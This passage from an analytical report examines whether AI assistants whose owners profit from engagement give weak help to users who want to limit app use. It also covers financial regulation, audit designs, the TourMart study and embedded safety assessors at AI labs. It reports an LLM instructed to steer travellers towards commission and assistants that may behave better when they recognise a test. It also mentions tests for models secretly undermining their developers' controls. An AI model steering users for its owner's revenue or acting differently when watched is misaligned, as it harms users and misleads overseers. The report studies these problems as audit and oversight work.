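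Schwab's existing fiduciary duty to these clients wasn't enough to prevent the problem, but it gave the SEC grounds to act, and the firm's internal analysis provided the evidence. The charges concerned what Schwab told its clients, so a firm that described the same arrangement truthfully might have been able to keep it. The disclosure experiments suggest that many clients wouldn't have known what to do with the information.

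### The rule on predictive technology that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the software, including AI, that brokers and investment advisers use with investors. The rule was meant to stop firms from using it to influence investors in ways that helped the firm and hurt the investor, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to check their technology for conflicts and eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interest first.

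The proposal would have required more than disclosure. If a firm's chatbot answered the mortgage question and tended to recommend staying invested, the firm would have had to find out whether its 1% fee was affecting the answers and, if so, correct them.

The proposal's weak point was its scope. According to Shu Firm's *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, it covered any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method" used to guide investors' behaviour. Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet comparing a mortgage rate with an expected return. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to broad and prescriptive compliance burdens and argued that regulation shouldn't stifle innovation or investors' access to products.

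The objection to the scope is reasonable, but the SEC could have addressed it by narrowing the rule to software that makes personal recommendations, or to cases where one answer earns the firm noticeably more than another. Instead, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal and 13 others on June 12, 2025.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC doesn't intend to issue a final version of the proposed rule. Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025) explains that any future rule would have to begin with a new proposal and new public comment. The older duties still apply when a firm gives investment advice through software, as they did to Schwab. But American firms have no specific obligation to test that software for conflicts before a client loses money.

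### What carries over to AI assistants

Most of these rules depend on licensing. The FCA could ban contingent charging and collect figures on its effects because pension advisers need its permission to work. Gambling operators also need a licence, so Britain could require them to prompt customers to set limits. Nobody needs a licence to advise people on watching less YouTube, so no regulator has a list of firms to inspect or licences to withdraw.

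Rules that rely on records are easier to apply to assistants, because a conversation with an assistant can leave a complete written account of the advice, whereas a meeting with a human adviser may leave only notes. The difficulty is giving researchers and regulators access to the records. Bhattacharya and colleagues had data on individual annuity sales, and the SEC could obtain Schwab's internal analysis. The equivalent evidence about an assistant would be its conversations and the owner's tests of whether its limits work, which the owner normally keeps private.

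Financial firms also keep suitability files, which record a client's circumstances and goals and the reasons a recommendation fits them. When a user asks for help limiting something, an assistant could similarly save the user's target, the tools it suggested and its reasons. An inspector could then see, for example, that a user had asked for a limit they couldn't override and that the assistant had mentioned only a timer. Such a file would also describe the user's habits and weaknesses in detail, so users might reasonably want to control who reads it.

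The result would be harder to judge than in finance, because researchers can calculate the risk-adjusted return on an annuity but have no comparable figure for the right amount of television. The user's own target is probably the best substitute. It is imperfect because a person who watches more than planned may have given in to temptation or changed their mind for a good reason.

Financial advisers and assistants differ most in how their owners or employers profit from bad advice. A regulator can ban a commission because one company pays it to another for a particular sale. Some assistants also earn commissions, for example on flights they recommend, and a similar ban could work for them. But when Gemini gives weak advice about limiting YouTube, nobody pays Google for that answer. Google earns the money later, through advertising in another part of the company. Charging the same fee whatever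 the assistant advises wouldn't help either, because the conflict comes from the advertising revenue.

Google also can't easily reject its conflict of interest, as some advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment did, unless it sells YouTube or has someone else handle requests to limit its use. Its position is closer to that of the advisers who had no choice, whose clients did worse after disclosure. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model may not exaggerate to make up for a warning as a person would, although the people who write its instructions could.

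An advantage of a duty of loyalty is that it applies even if nobody can trace a payment to a particular answer. Some scholars and lawmakers have considered extending such a duty to AI. To enforce it, someone would still have to show that the assistant's advice was worse than it should have been. In the Schwab case, the firm had already done that analysis itself.

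## Can an assistant's conflict of interest be audited?

The SEC obtained Schwab's own analysis, which let it show that Schwab's cash requirement hurt clients. A researcher who suspects that Gemini treats YouTube too leniently has only Gemini's answers. Comparing those answers with the right alternatives can reveal unequal treatment, but without the owner's records it is much harder to establish the reasons for that treatment or its effect on how much people watch.

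### A paired test with two assistants

Suppose Gemini gives worse help with limiting YouTube than with limiting TikTok. Google's interests might explain this, but so might differences between the apps. Many people watch YouTube on a television or use it for work, so any assistant might find it harder to limit. To separate the explanations, a tester needs a second assistant whose owner has no stake in either app. The test then runs as follows:

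1. Write several dozen limiting requests in ordinary language, such as "I want to stop after 30 minutes of YouTube a day. Can you set that up?" Make a copy of each that changes only the name of the app.
2. Send both versions to Gemini in new conversations, using the same kind of phone and account.
3. Send the same requests to the second assistant. Claude is a reasonable choice because Anthropic runs no video service, though Google has invested in Anthropic, so even Claude isn't perfectly neutral.
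4. Score every answer by the same standard, and hide the app's name from whoever does the scoring.
5. For each assistant, subtract the YouTube score from the TikTok score. Then subtract Claude's gap from Gemini's.

Here is an example with invented scores, which give the share of answers that met the standard.

| Assistant | Limit TikTok | Limit YouTube | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
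| Claude | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| Gemini's gap minus Claude's | – | – | 10 points |

Both assistants do worse with YouTube, which suggests that about 8 points of Gemini's gap come from the app itself. The other 10 are specific to Gemini. If Gemini can control the phone and Claude can't, that difference should affect both apps about equally and cancel out.

A gap of 10 points could mean that Gemini is too lenient with YouTube or too strict with a rival. The individual scores help distinguish the two. Gemini scores 13 points below Claude on YouTube but only 3 points below on TikTok, so in this example the problem is mainly how Gemini treats YouTube.

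A result of zero wouldn't clear Google completely. If Gemini scored 20% on both apps and Claude scored 60% on both, the result would be zero, but Gemini would still be much worse at helping people limit anything. That could suit Google, because other apps carry its advertising too. A tester should therefore publish all four scores along with the final difference.

### What counts as a good answer

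The points at which a limit can lose its force provide a checklist for scoring.

| Where the limit can weaken | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Offer and range | Whether the answer names a tool that enforces the requested cap, or suggests a looser one |
| Default | Whether the limit applies again tomorrow without a new request |
| Steps | How many actions the user still has to take |
| Override | How many actions and minutes it takes to continue past the cap |
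| Wavering | What the assistant does when the user asks for 20 more minutes at night |
| Measurement | Whether the assistant offers to check total viewing on all devices |

The last row is a poor substitute for knowing what the owner measures, which a tester can't learn from a conversation.

Scorers can easily miss omissions, because an answer that recommends a weak timer looks helpful to someone who doesn't know about a stronger blocker. Before starting, the tester should list every limit available for each app on the test phone, including those made by other companies, and then score the answers against that list.

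An average of the six rows could also mislead, because a limit that takes one tap to set is little help to someone who expects to waver if it also takes one tap to remove. A stricter standard would pass an answer only if it names a tool that enforces the user's cap, gives correct instructions and doesn't suggest something else to watch. The last condition matters because many of the models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* solved a student's maths problem and then promoted a sponsor.

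The tester should choose the main score in advance. If six independent scores each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

### How many conversations it takes

An assistant may answer the same request well on one occasion and badly on the next, so a handful of conversations proves little. For two pass rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

Conversations per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

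The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 conversations per group. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

These figures are for comparing two groups, such as Gemini on YouTube and Gemini on TikTok. The full test has four groups, and the uncertainty in all four adds up. Finding a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 780 conversations per group, or 3,100 in total. A 5-point difference takes about 12,500 in total.

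Software can send that many requests to a model fairly cheaply through a developer service. Testing the Gemini app on actual phones would be slower but closer to what users experience.

The tester could reach 385 by repeating a single request, but the result would apply only to that wording. Several dozen wordings, each used for both apps, better represent what users receive. A wording that confuses the assistant will also tend to lower both scores, leaving the gap between them much the same.

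### TourMart's test of travel assistants

Researchers have come closer to auditing how assistants handle commissions than how they handle users' requests to limit something the owner profits from. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) is designed to give a travel company a single number for how far its assistant steers customers towards whatever pays the company more. The test uses a simulated market of hotels, airlines and travellers.

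One language model plays the company's assistant and, instructed to maximize commission, writes a message recommending a package. A second model, playing the traveller, reads the message and rates the package's fit and risk, its own trust in the offer and its sense of urgency. It also rates the same package after reading a plain template that gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras.

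A fixed formula then decides whether the traveller accepts. In simplified form, the traveller accepts if:

value − price + budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ the gain this traveller requires

If a traveller has a $2,000 budget and a persuasive message raises the fit rating by 0.5, the package seems to be worth $30 more, which could change a close decision. At the main settings, the formula caps the message's total effect at 5% of the budget.

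Liu defines steering as the acceptance rate with the sales message minus the rate with the template. Across 143 pairs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen playing the traveller accepted 56.6% of packages after the sales message and 49.0% after the template, so steering was 7.7 percentage points. The model's decisions differed in 13 pairs, and in 12 of those it accepted only after the sales message. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

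When Meta's Llama 3.1 played the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points. All five changed decisions favoured the sales message, but five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A follow-up with 270 pairs found a statistically significant difference of 3.0 points.

Using the same traveller and package in both halves of each pair made the test much more efficient. If the two groups had been made up of unrelated travellers, each would have needed about 660 to reliably detect a difference of 7.7 points.

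The main weakness is that the pursuit of commission may not explain the extra bookings. The sales message differs from the template in style and length as well as purpose, and a friendly message written only to help might also have increased bookings. The simulator includes an instruction to maximize the traveller's welfare, but the main comparison doesn't use it. Comparing messages written under that instruction with the commission messages would better isolate the effect of the company's interest.

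The number also applies only to close decisions, because Liu selected travellers who were near the point of accepting. A company that reported "7.7 extra bookings per 100 customers" would overstate the result. But the test keeps the package fixed, so it can't detect an assistant that steers people by choosing a more expensive hotel in the first place.

The model that wrote the messages failed one of Liu's six quality checks because it refused or hedged in 55.9% of its answers, above the 20% limit. The test also involved no real travel company or human customers.

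However, evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Liu cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which shoppers chose sponsored e-books 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4% with ordinary search. Most did not notice the assistant steering them.

### What a tester outside the company can't see

A new test account may not receive the same answers as a person who has watched YouTube for ten years. Suppose Gemini gave weaker help only to the heaviest 5% of users, and their pass rate fell from 60% to 40%. The overall pass rate would fall by one point, and a tester would need about 38,000 conversations per group to detect the change. A tester whose accounts resembled those of heavy users could detect the problem with about 95 conversations per group, but would first have to build a convincing viewing history on many accounts.

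An owner can also change the model or its instructions without telling anyone. If a tester asked about TikTok in the first week and YouTube in the second, a change between the two could look like favouritism. Mixing the requests in random order prevents this mistake. Later changes could still make the result out of date, so testers would have to repeat the test every few months and publish the dates.

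The assistant might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the reasons testing a finished model from outside is inadequate. The actors who visited financial advisers could pass for ordinary clients, but an account that sends several hundred nearly identical requests doesn't look like an ordinary user's. Volunteers could each send one or two requests from their own accounts. That would also make the sample more realistic, though the answers might reveal private details that the volunteers would have to agree to share.

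Even a perfect set of answers wouldn't show whether people watched less. Measuring that takes a randomized trial, and the number of people depends on how much their daily use varies:

People per group = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If daily use of the app has a standard deviation of 80 minutes, detecting a change of 1.5 minutes a day, about what TikTok's 60-minute prompt achieved, takes about 45,000 people in each group. TikTok can run such a trial on its own users within weeks. A university would have to recruit 90,000 people and persuade them to install tracking software. Adjusting for each person's use before the trial would reduce the number to about 16,000 per group if earlier and later use had a correlation of 0.8, but that is still far beyond most research budgets.

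Outsiders can detect the effect of a strong tool much more easily than that of a weak one. Detecting a reduction of 22 minutes, as in *Digital Addiction*, would take only about 210 people per group.

They can also show that a tool does little. With 2,000 people per group, the margin of error would be about five minutes a day. If such a trial found a reduction of one minute, researchers couldn't say whether the tool worked at all, but they could rule out a reduction of much more than six minutes. That would be enough to challenge a company that advertised the tool as a serious way to cut down.

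### Records that would settle the matter

The owner's records could answer questions that no outside test can reach. An auditor would want six kinds:

- Launch criteria, meaning the conditions a feature must meet before release. A rule that a limit mustn't reduce viewing by more than a certain amount would put a ceiling on how well it could work.
- The measures by which the owner judges success. By Kentucky's account, TikTok's didn't include reductions in screen time.
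- Experiment results, including those for versions the owner didn't release. If a ten-minute wait had cut viewing by 12% and the owner released a reminder that cut it by 1%, the auditor should ask why.
- Training objectives. If training rewarded answers after which people kept using the owner's products, the model could have learned to steer them without any instruction to do so.
- The full system instructions, with their dates and any versions for particular groups of users.
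- The bonus terms of the managers responsible for the limit, which would show whether they earn more when viewing rises.

Experiment results are the most valuable of these records because they measure what a limit does. The other records help explain why the owner chose it, and they need careful reading. For example, if a company says it reviews large falls in viewing only to catch faults, an auditor can check whether it reviews large rises too.

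The auditor also needs the complete record of experiments, because an owner that chose which ones to hand over could leave out the experiment showing the limit that worked best. A complete record would also protect a company from the selective quotation that TikTok complained of.

### What the Digital Services Act has opened up

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives outsiders some access by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The companies choose and pay their auditors. The law bars fees that depend on the audit's result and restricts what other work an auditor can do for the company, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient.

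These audits check whether a company has met its legal obligations, such as assessing the risks of its service and taking steps to reduce them. An auditor can confirm that a company considered compulsive use and introduced a time limit without measuring how much the limit reduces use. TikTok and Meta had both been through yearly audits but were still using easily dismissed reminders when the European Commission objected to them in 2026.

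Auditing is difficult partly because, as Liu points out, the law forbids designs that distort people's free and informed decisions but doesn't specify a test for this. The Commission also applies the law's duties to individual services, so an audit of YouTube doesn't automatically cover Gemini.

Access to data has advanced more slowly. Researchers have a right to data that is already public on a platform, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data burdensome to get. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

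Since October 29, 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study risks in the European Union. The Commission's rules list the results of experiments on new features as an example. Such results could give researchers the evidence about time limits that has so far emerged mainly through lawsuits. However, a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The value of such requests for studying tools that limit use also remains unproven.

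### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two AI companies let outside assessors work on their premises, which the law did not require. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the team's six members publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

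OpenAI followed a month later with four organizations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their subjects and some of the restrictions. Its sources are the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's plans as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
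| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

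None of these descriptions mentions commercial conflicts of interest. The evaluations in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) test for models that undermine the people who control them. An assistant that kept users watching because its owner wanted them to keep watching would be obeying the people who control it, so it could pass all of these tests.

Transluce's work comes closest to auditing this conflict of interest, because an assistant could steer users by manipulating them. But its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent checking whether OpenAI's existing tests detect manipulation, not whether ChatGPT's advice favours OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's examples of outside testing for GPT-5 included autonomy, scheming, laboratory work and cyberattacks, but not commercial steering.

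Widening safety assessments to cover conflicts of interest might take little extra access. METR's agreement gives it samples of OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, and Transluce can read many transcripts from earlier runs. The same kinds of material could help show whether training rewarded answers that kept people using the product. But an assessor of model safety would have no obvious reason to see business records about bonuses, launch criteria and experiments on users.

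The agreements also don't involve Google, Meta, Apple or Amazon, the owners with the most revenue at stake when users ask to watch, scroll or spend less. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so these three do sometimes allow outside scrutiny.

### What the companies may hold back

Critics say that OpenAI's assessors have less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Those messages could matter as much as the model in an audit of a tool that users rely on to set limits, because they might show why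 the company rejected a stronger version.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Redaction may be the bigger obstacle for a commercial audit. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both say publicly when redactions affect their conclusions.

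METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The arrangement still allowed open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

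Nearly all the evidence about a commercial conflict is commercially sensitive, so a company with the right to redact such material could remove most of an audit report. An auditor could avoid some of these redactions by publishing percentages instead of financial figures. For example, the auditor could report that the company tested a limit that cut viewing by 12% and released one that cut it by 1%, without disclosing revenue per minute. A good agreement would specify in advance that the company may not redact such results.

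Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. Users benefit if an owner repairs a weak limit early. But the published report should still describe the limit as the assessor first found it. Otherwise, the owner could neglect its tools between audits without hurting its reputation.

### Money and independence

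The assessors depend less on the companies' money than auditors under the Digital Services Act. METR relies on donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones, but it uses significant free access to the companies' models. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

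Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

Even when an audit is independently funded, the company still controls access, as the bet365 trials showed. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything the original agreement doesn't cover. An assessor that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to publish its harshest conclusions, even if the company doesn't pay it.

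Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This will show readers which questions the company wouldn't answer, though it won't supply the missing evidence.

### Which claims an auditor can check

Auditors need claims that could turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. Claims about limiting tools are often just as vague, but they would be easier to make precise. An auditor can test a promise about minutes or pass rates, but not a promise to "support healthy habits".

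| Claim an owner might make | What would test it | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Our assistant limits our own app as readily as a rival's | A paired test | Anyone with a modest budget |
| Users can't remove this limit before tomorrow | Setting the limit and trying to remove it | Anyone |
| The limit saves people about 20 minutes a day | A randomized trial with a few hundred people | A funded research team |
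| The limit saves people a minute or two a day | A trial with tens of thousands of people | The owner, or an auditor with its records |
| We didn't reward the assistant for keeping people in our apps | Training objectives and records | An auditor with inside access |
| We don't reject limits for working too well | Launch criteria and every relevant experiment | An auditor with inside access |
| We would have built the same tool if we earned nothing from viewing | No available evidence | Nobody |

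The paired test is worth running now because it is inexpensive and doesn't require the owner's permission. A large gap would give regulators and journalists a reason to demand internal records. A small gap would suggest that any weakness in the assistant isn't specific to the owner's product, at least for users who resemble the test accounts.

Auditors will usually be unable to establish motive. Several people decide what a company releases, and they may have different reasons or never write them down. One manager might oppose a firm limit because it would reduce revenue and another because users complained about it in testing. There may also be no motive to find, because a model can favour its maker without anyone having intended it.

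Documents occasionally state a motive plainly, as one of TikTok's did, but an auditor can't count on finding such a document, and a company that expects an audit will write more carefully. Experiments are harder to disguise than motives. If a company tested a strong limit, saw that it worked and released a weaker one, an auditor with the full record can report that sequence without knowing anyone's motive.

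## What arrangements would give users reason to trust the assistant?

Users can't inspect an owner's training objectives or bonus terms, but they can choose or demand arrangements that depend less on the owner's goodwill. The table compares four of them.

| Arrangement | Incentive that remains | What the user can verify | Cost | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate party holds the limit | The separate party wants to keep its customers | Whether the limit holds | A fee, or sharing private data with another company | People whose devices or accounts it can't cover |
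| The owner holds the limit but can't easily weaken it | The owner still earns more from heavier use | The delay and the default, but not the effect unless the owner publishes it | Less freedom to change one's mind | People who never set a limit |
| The assistant earns its money differently | Renewals, upgrades and the owner's other products | Whether advertisements appear, but not how the owner trained the model | A subscription, or a smaller free service | People who can't pay |
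| The law requires loyalty | The same revenue, with a penalty for putting it first | Very little without a regulator or a court | Compliance, and closer monitoring of users | People whose assistant falls outside the law |

### Giving the limit to someone else

Most British banks let customers block gambling payments. The Behavioural Insights Team reports in *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023) that customers who switch a block off usually have to wait 48 hours before they can gamble with that account again. The bank doesn't keep what its customers lose, so it has much less reason than a casino to make the block weak.

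A bank can also refuse payments to unlicensed casinos, which GAMSTOP doesn't cover, as long as it can tell what the payment is for. But a block works at only one bank. In a survey of 2,185 people in the UK who often gambled online, BIT found that six in ten made their deposits from a single account. The others would need a block at every bank they use.

For videos and games, the closest equivalent is an independent blocking app. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Apple's easily ignored time limits with Freedom, desktop software that can block websites with no override. The paper reviews earlier research which found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but that people often get frustrated and abandon them. The maker of a blocker therefore has a milder conflict of interest. It earns nothing from the videos, but it may soften its product to keep customers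 who would be better off with a strict one.

A user can also ask an assistant whose owner has little or no stake in the answer, such as Claude when the question is about YouTube. This takes little effort, but an assistant that can only give advice can't enforce a limit by closing an app at 11 p.m.

### The access a blocker needs

To enforce a limit on a phone, an outside app needs the operating system to let it see which app is open and for how long, and cover or close that app when the time runs out. It must also be able to keep running in the background and stay in place if the user tries to delete it or withdraw its permissions. Without that last ability, a user can get round even the strictest block by deleting the blocking app, but it is also the hardest to grant safely, because malicious software could use it to avoid being removed.

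Apple and Google decide how much of this access to allow, which let Apple remove rival parental-control apps. The interface Apple later opened to outside developers suggests that safer access is possible. A rule could require phone makers to give outside blockers the same powers as their own tools, with strict conditions on the use of data.

The company whose product the user wants to limit may also control access to the data needed to limit it. Lukoff and colleagues built an app that showed YouTube videos in a less distracting way, and the app needed data from YouTube. YouTube gave developers a default quota of 10,000 units a day, down from 1 million at the time of earlier research. Each search used 100 units, so the quota would have covered at most 100 searches a day across all users.

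The researchers applied for a larger quota and got no reply. They then asked personal contacts in management at Google, who couldn't get the request approved. Finally, they paid to use a different Google search service. About two years later, YouTube launched a programme giving researchers more access. A small company trying to build a similar product might have given up.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

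An owner can also keep the tool but give up some of the power to weaken it. For example, it can let users tighten a limit immediately but make them wait before loosening it.

In the earlier example of present bias, the user gives in at 11 p.m. because the pleasure of another hour of videos is immediate. If a change requested tonight applies only from tomorrow night, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future. The pleasure then counts as 8 and the tiredness as 9.6, as they did in the morning, so the user has no reason to ask for the change.

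Some people will ask anyway, for example because they are angry or trying to win back a loss. An owner could ask them to confirm the change the next morning and cancel it if they don't.

A user can check the delay by trying to loosen a limit. But the owner could still shorten the delay in a later update. The owner could make its promise more credible by committing to announce such changes in advance and apply them only to limits that users set afterwards.

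Defaults matter too, because many people keep them. BIT showed 6,049 British gamblers a mock banking app with a gambling block. Four of the five groups could also set a monthly spending limit. People set an average limit of £123 when the app suggested no amount, and about £91 when it suggested £30. Around a third of those who saw the £30 suggestion kept it. Among the people at high risk who set a limit, 52% chose £30 or less when the app suggested £30, compared with 26% when it suggested nothing.

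The £30 figure came from a public guideline that associates gambling no more than 1% of household income with a low risk of harm. BIT applied the guideline to the median British income, so £30 would be too high for many poorer customers. Still, anyone can check where the figure came from and see that it doesn't depend on the bank's revenue. bet365 could not have justified its menu of limits up to £100,000 in the same way.

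The experiment also suggests that offering a weaker tool can draw people away from a stronger one. Offering a spending limit raised the share of people who chose either tool by 6 to 11 percentage points. But people with more serious gambling problems were more likely to choose the limit over the block, and some of them might otherwise have chosen the block. These choices were hypothetical, so they can't show how large the effect would be at a real bank.

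A delay or a good default may not make people use a product less, and only published trial results would show whether it does. Few owners would volunteer figures like TikTok's 1.4%, so a regulator might have to require owners to publish them.

### Switching between two versions of YouTube

A strict limit can also block things people want. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that 48% were trying to take more control of their time on YouTube or planned to within a month. Watching less accounted for 37% of the goals people gave, but 51% concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos or fewer recommended ones, and a daily cap does little for those goals.

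The researchers designed SwitchTube as an "adaptable commitment interface", which holds people to an intention but lets them change modes. Focus mode opened with a search bar, hid recommendations by default and didn't play the next video automatically. Explore mode opened with recommendations and played one video after another. A third version, Switch, let people move between the two modes whenever they liked.

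Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used each version of the app for a week. After using it, they rated their experience from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

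Switch scored clearly higher than Explore on all three ratings, but clearly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. Some people searched in Focus mode and then turned on Explore to find related videos. One participant said they realized how much autoplay kept them watching when they used Focus.

The experiment doesn't show that a switch reduces viewing. People spent more time in Focus than in Explore, and the researchers didn't measure whether viewing on YouTube itself changed. Everyone also used Switch last, so familiarity may have raised its ratings. Explore was a poor imitation of YouTube, because its recommendations weren't personal and it added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting.

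Lukoff and colleagues suggest that designers could use the result for Focus to persuade companies that such a mode needn't hurt their business. It is therefore realistic to ask an owner for this mode, but the owner could also offer it in place of a cap that would reduce viewing time. A better design would combine the two, letting users change modes freely but making them wait before raising their daily cap.

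### What a ban on advertising could cost

Advertising gives an assistant's owner a reason to prolong conversations, so banning it might seem the simplest solution. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, show how a ban could leave some people with no useful service. In their model, one company offers several plans for its assistant and chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising in each. A customer's benefit from a plan is:

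Benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

Here q is the quality of the service and θ is how much the customer values quality, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across customers. The amount of advertising, α, runs from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. The maximum amount destroys a share δ of the quality, for example because people trust the advice less or hold back information about themselves. Supplying quality costs the company q²/2, and it earns:

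Advertising revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The first part grows with quality, because a more capable assistant can match advertisements to people better. The second part doesn't depend on quality.

Without advertising, the company offers nothing useful to the half of customers who value quality least. It could charge them a little for a basic plan, but higher-paying customers would then be tempted to switch to it. Advertising can make the basic plan worth offering despite that risk.

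The next table uses values from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations (λ = 0.2, r = 0.15 and δ = 0.6). Their formulas give the group sizes.

| Customers, from those who value quality least | What they get when the company can advertise | Compared with no advertising |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | No useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum advertising and a more capable assistant | Better off |
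| Next 18% | Some advertising and a less capable assistant | Worse off |
| Last 15% | No advertising and the same assistant at a higher price | Worse off |

More than half of the people who gain would have no useful service without advertising. The last group loses even though it sees no advertisements, because the plans just below theirs have become less attractive and the company can charge more for avoiding them.

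A cap on advertising can leave customers better off than a ban. In another example, where the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of the quality, customers' total benefit is 0.032 with no restriction, 0.042 under a ban, and 0.049 when advertising is capped at 78% of the maximum. But in the example in the table, a slight restriction would reduce customers' total benefit because some would lose their service.

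These numbers are illustrative, and competition might change the results. The model leaves out self-control problems. In it, customers always benefit from a better assistant, whereas someone who wants to chat less might be worse off with one that is harder to stop using. The model therefore supports using advertising to pay for wider access, but not placing an ad for food delivery under advice on spending less on takeaway. Banning ads only in conversations like that one would probably leave most of the revenue that pays for free service.

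### What the companies promise

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. *Claude is a space to think*, which the company published in February 2026, promises no sponsored links, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give Anthropic a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude. Anthropic can still change this policy, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

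Anthropic also writes that when people ask for recommendations, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", which is an overstatement. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gains when customers renew or buy a bigger plan. It therefore still has a conflict of interest when someone asks Claude for help using Claude less. Charging by the amount of use would make that conflict worse.

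OpenAI sells advertising but promises to limit its effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and will always offer a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan. The promise about time addresses the conflict directly, but users can't check it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that without access to the training, users can't tell whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product.

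By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this came to less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI would therefore lose very little if one person chatted less, but it is trying to earn more from each conversation. It plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, and in October it confirmed that it was testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT works on an answer, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026).

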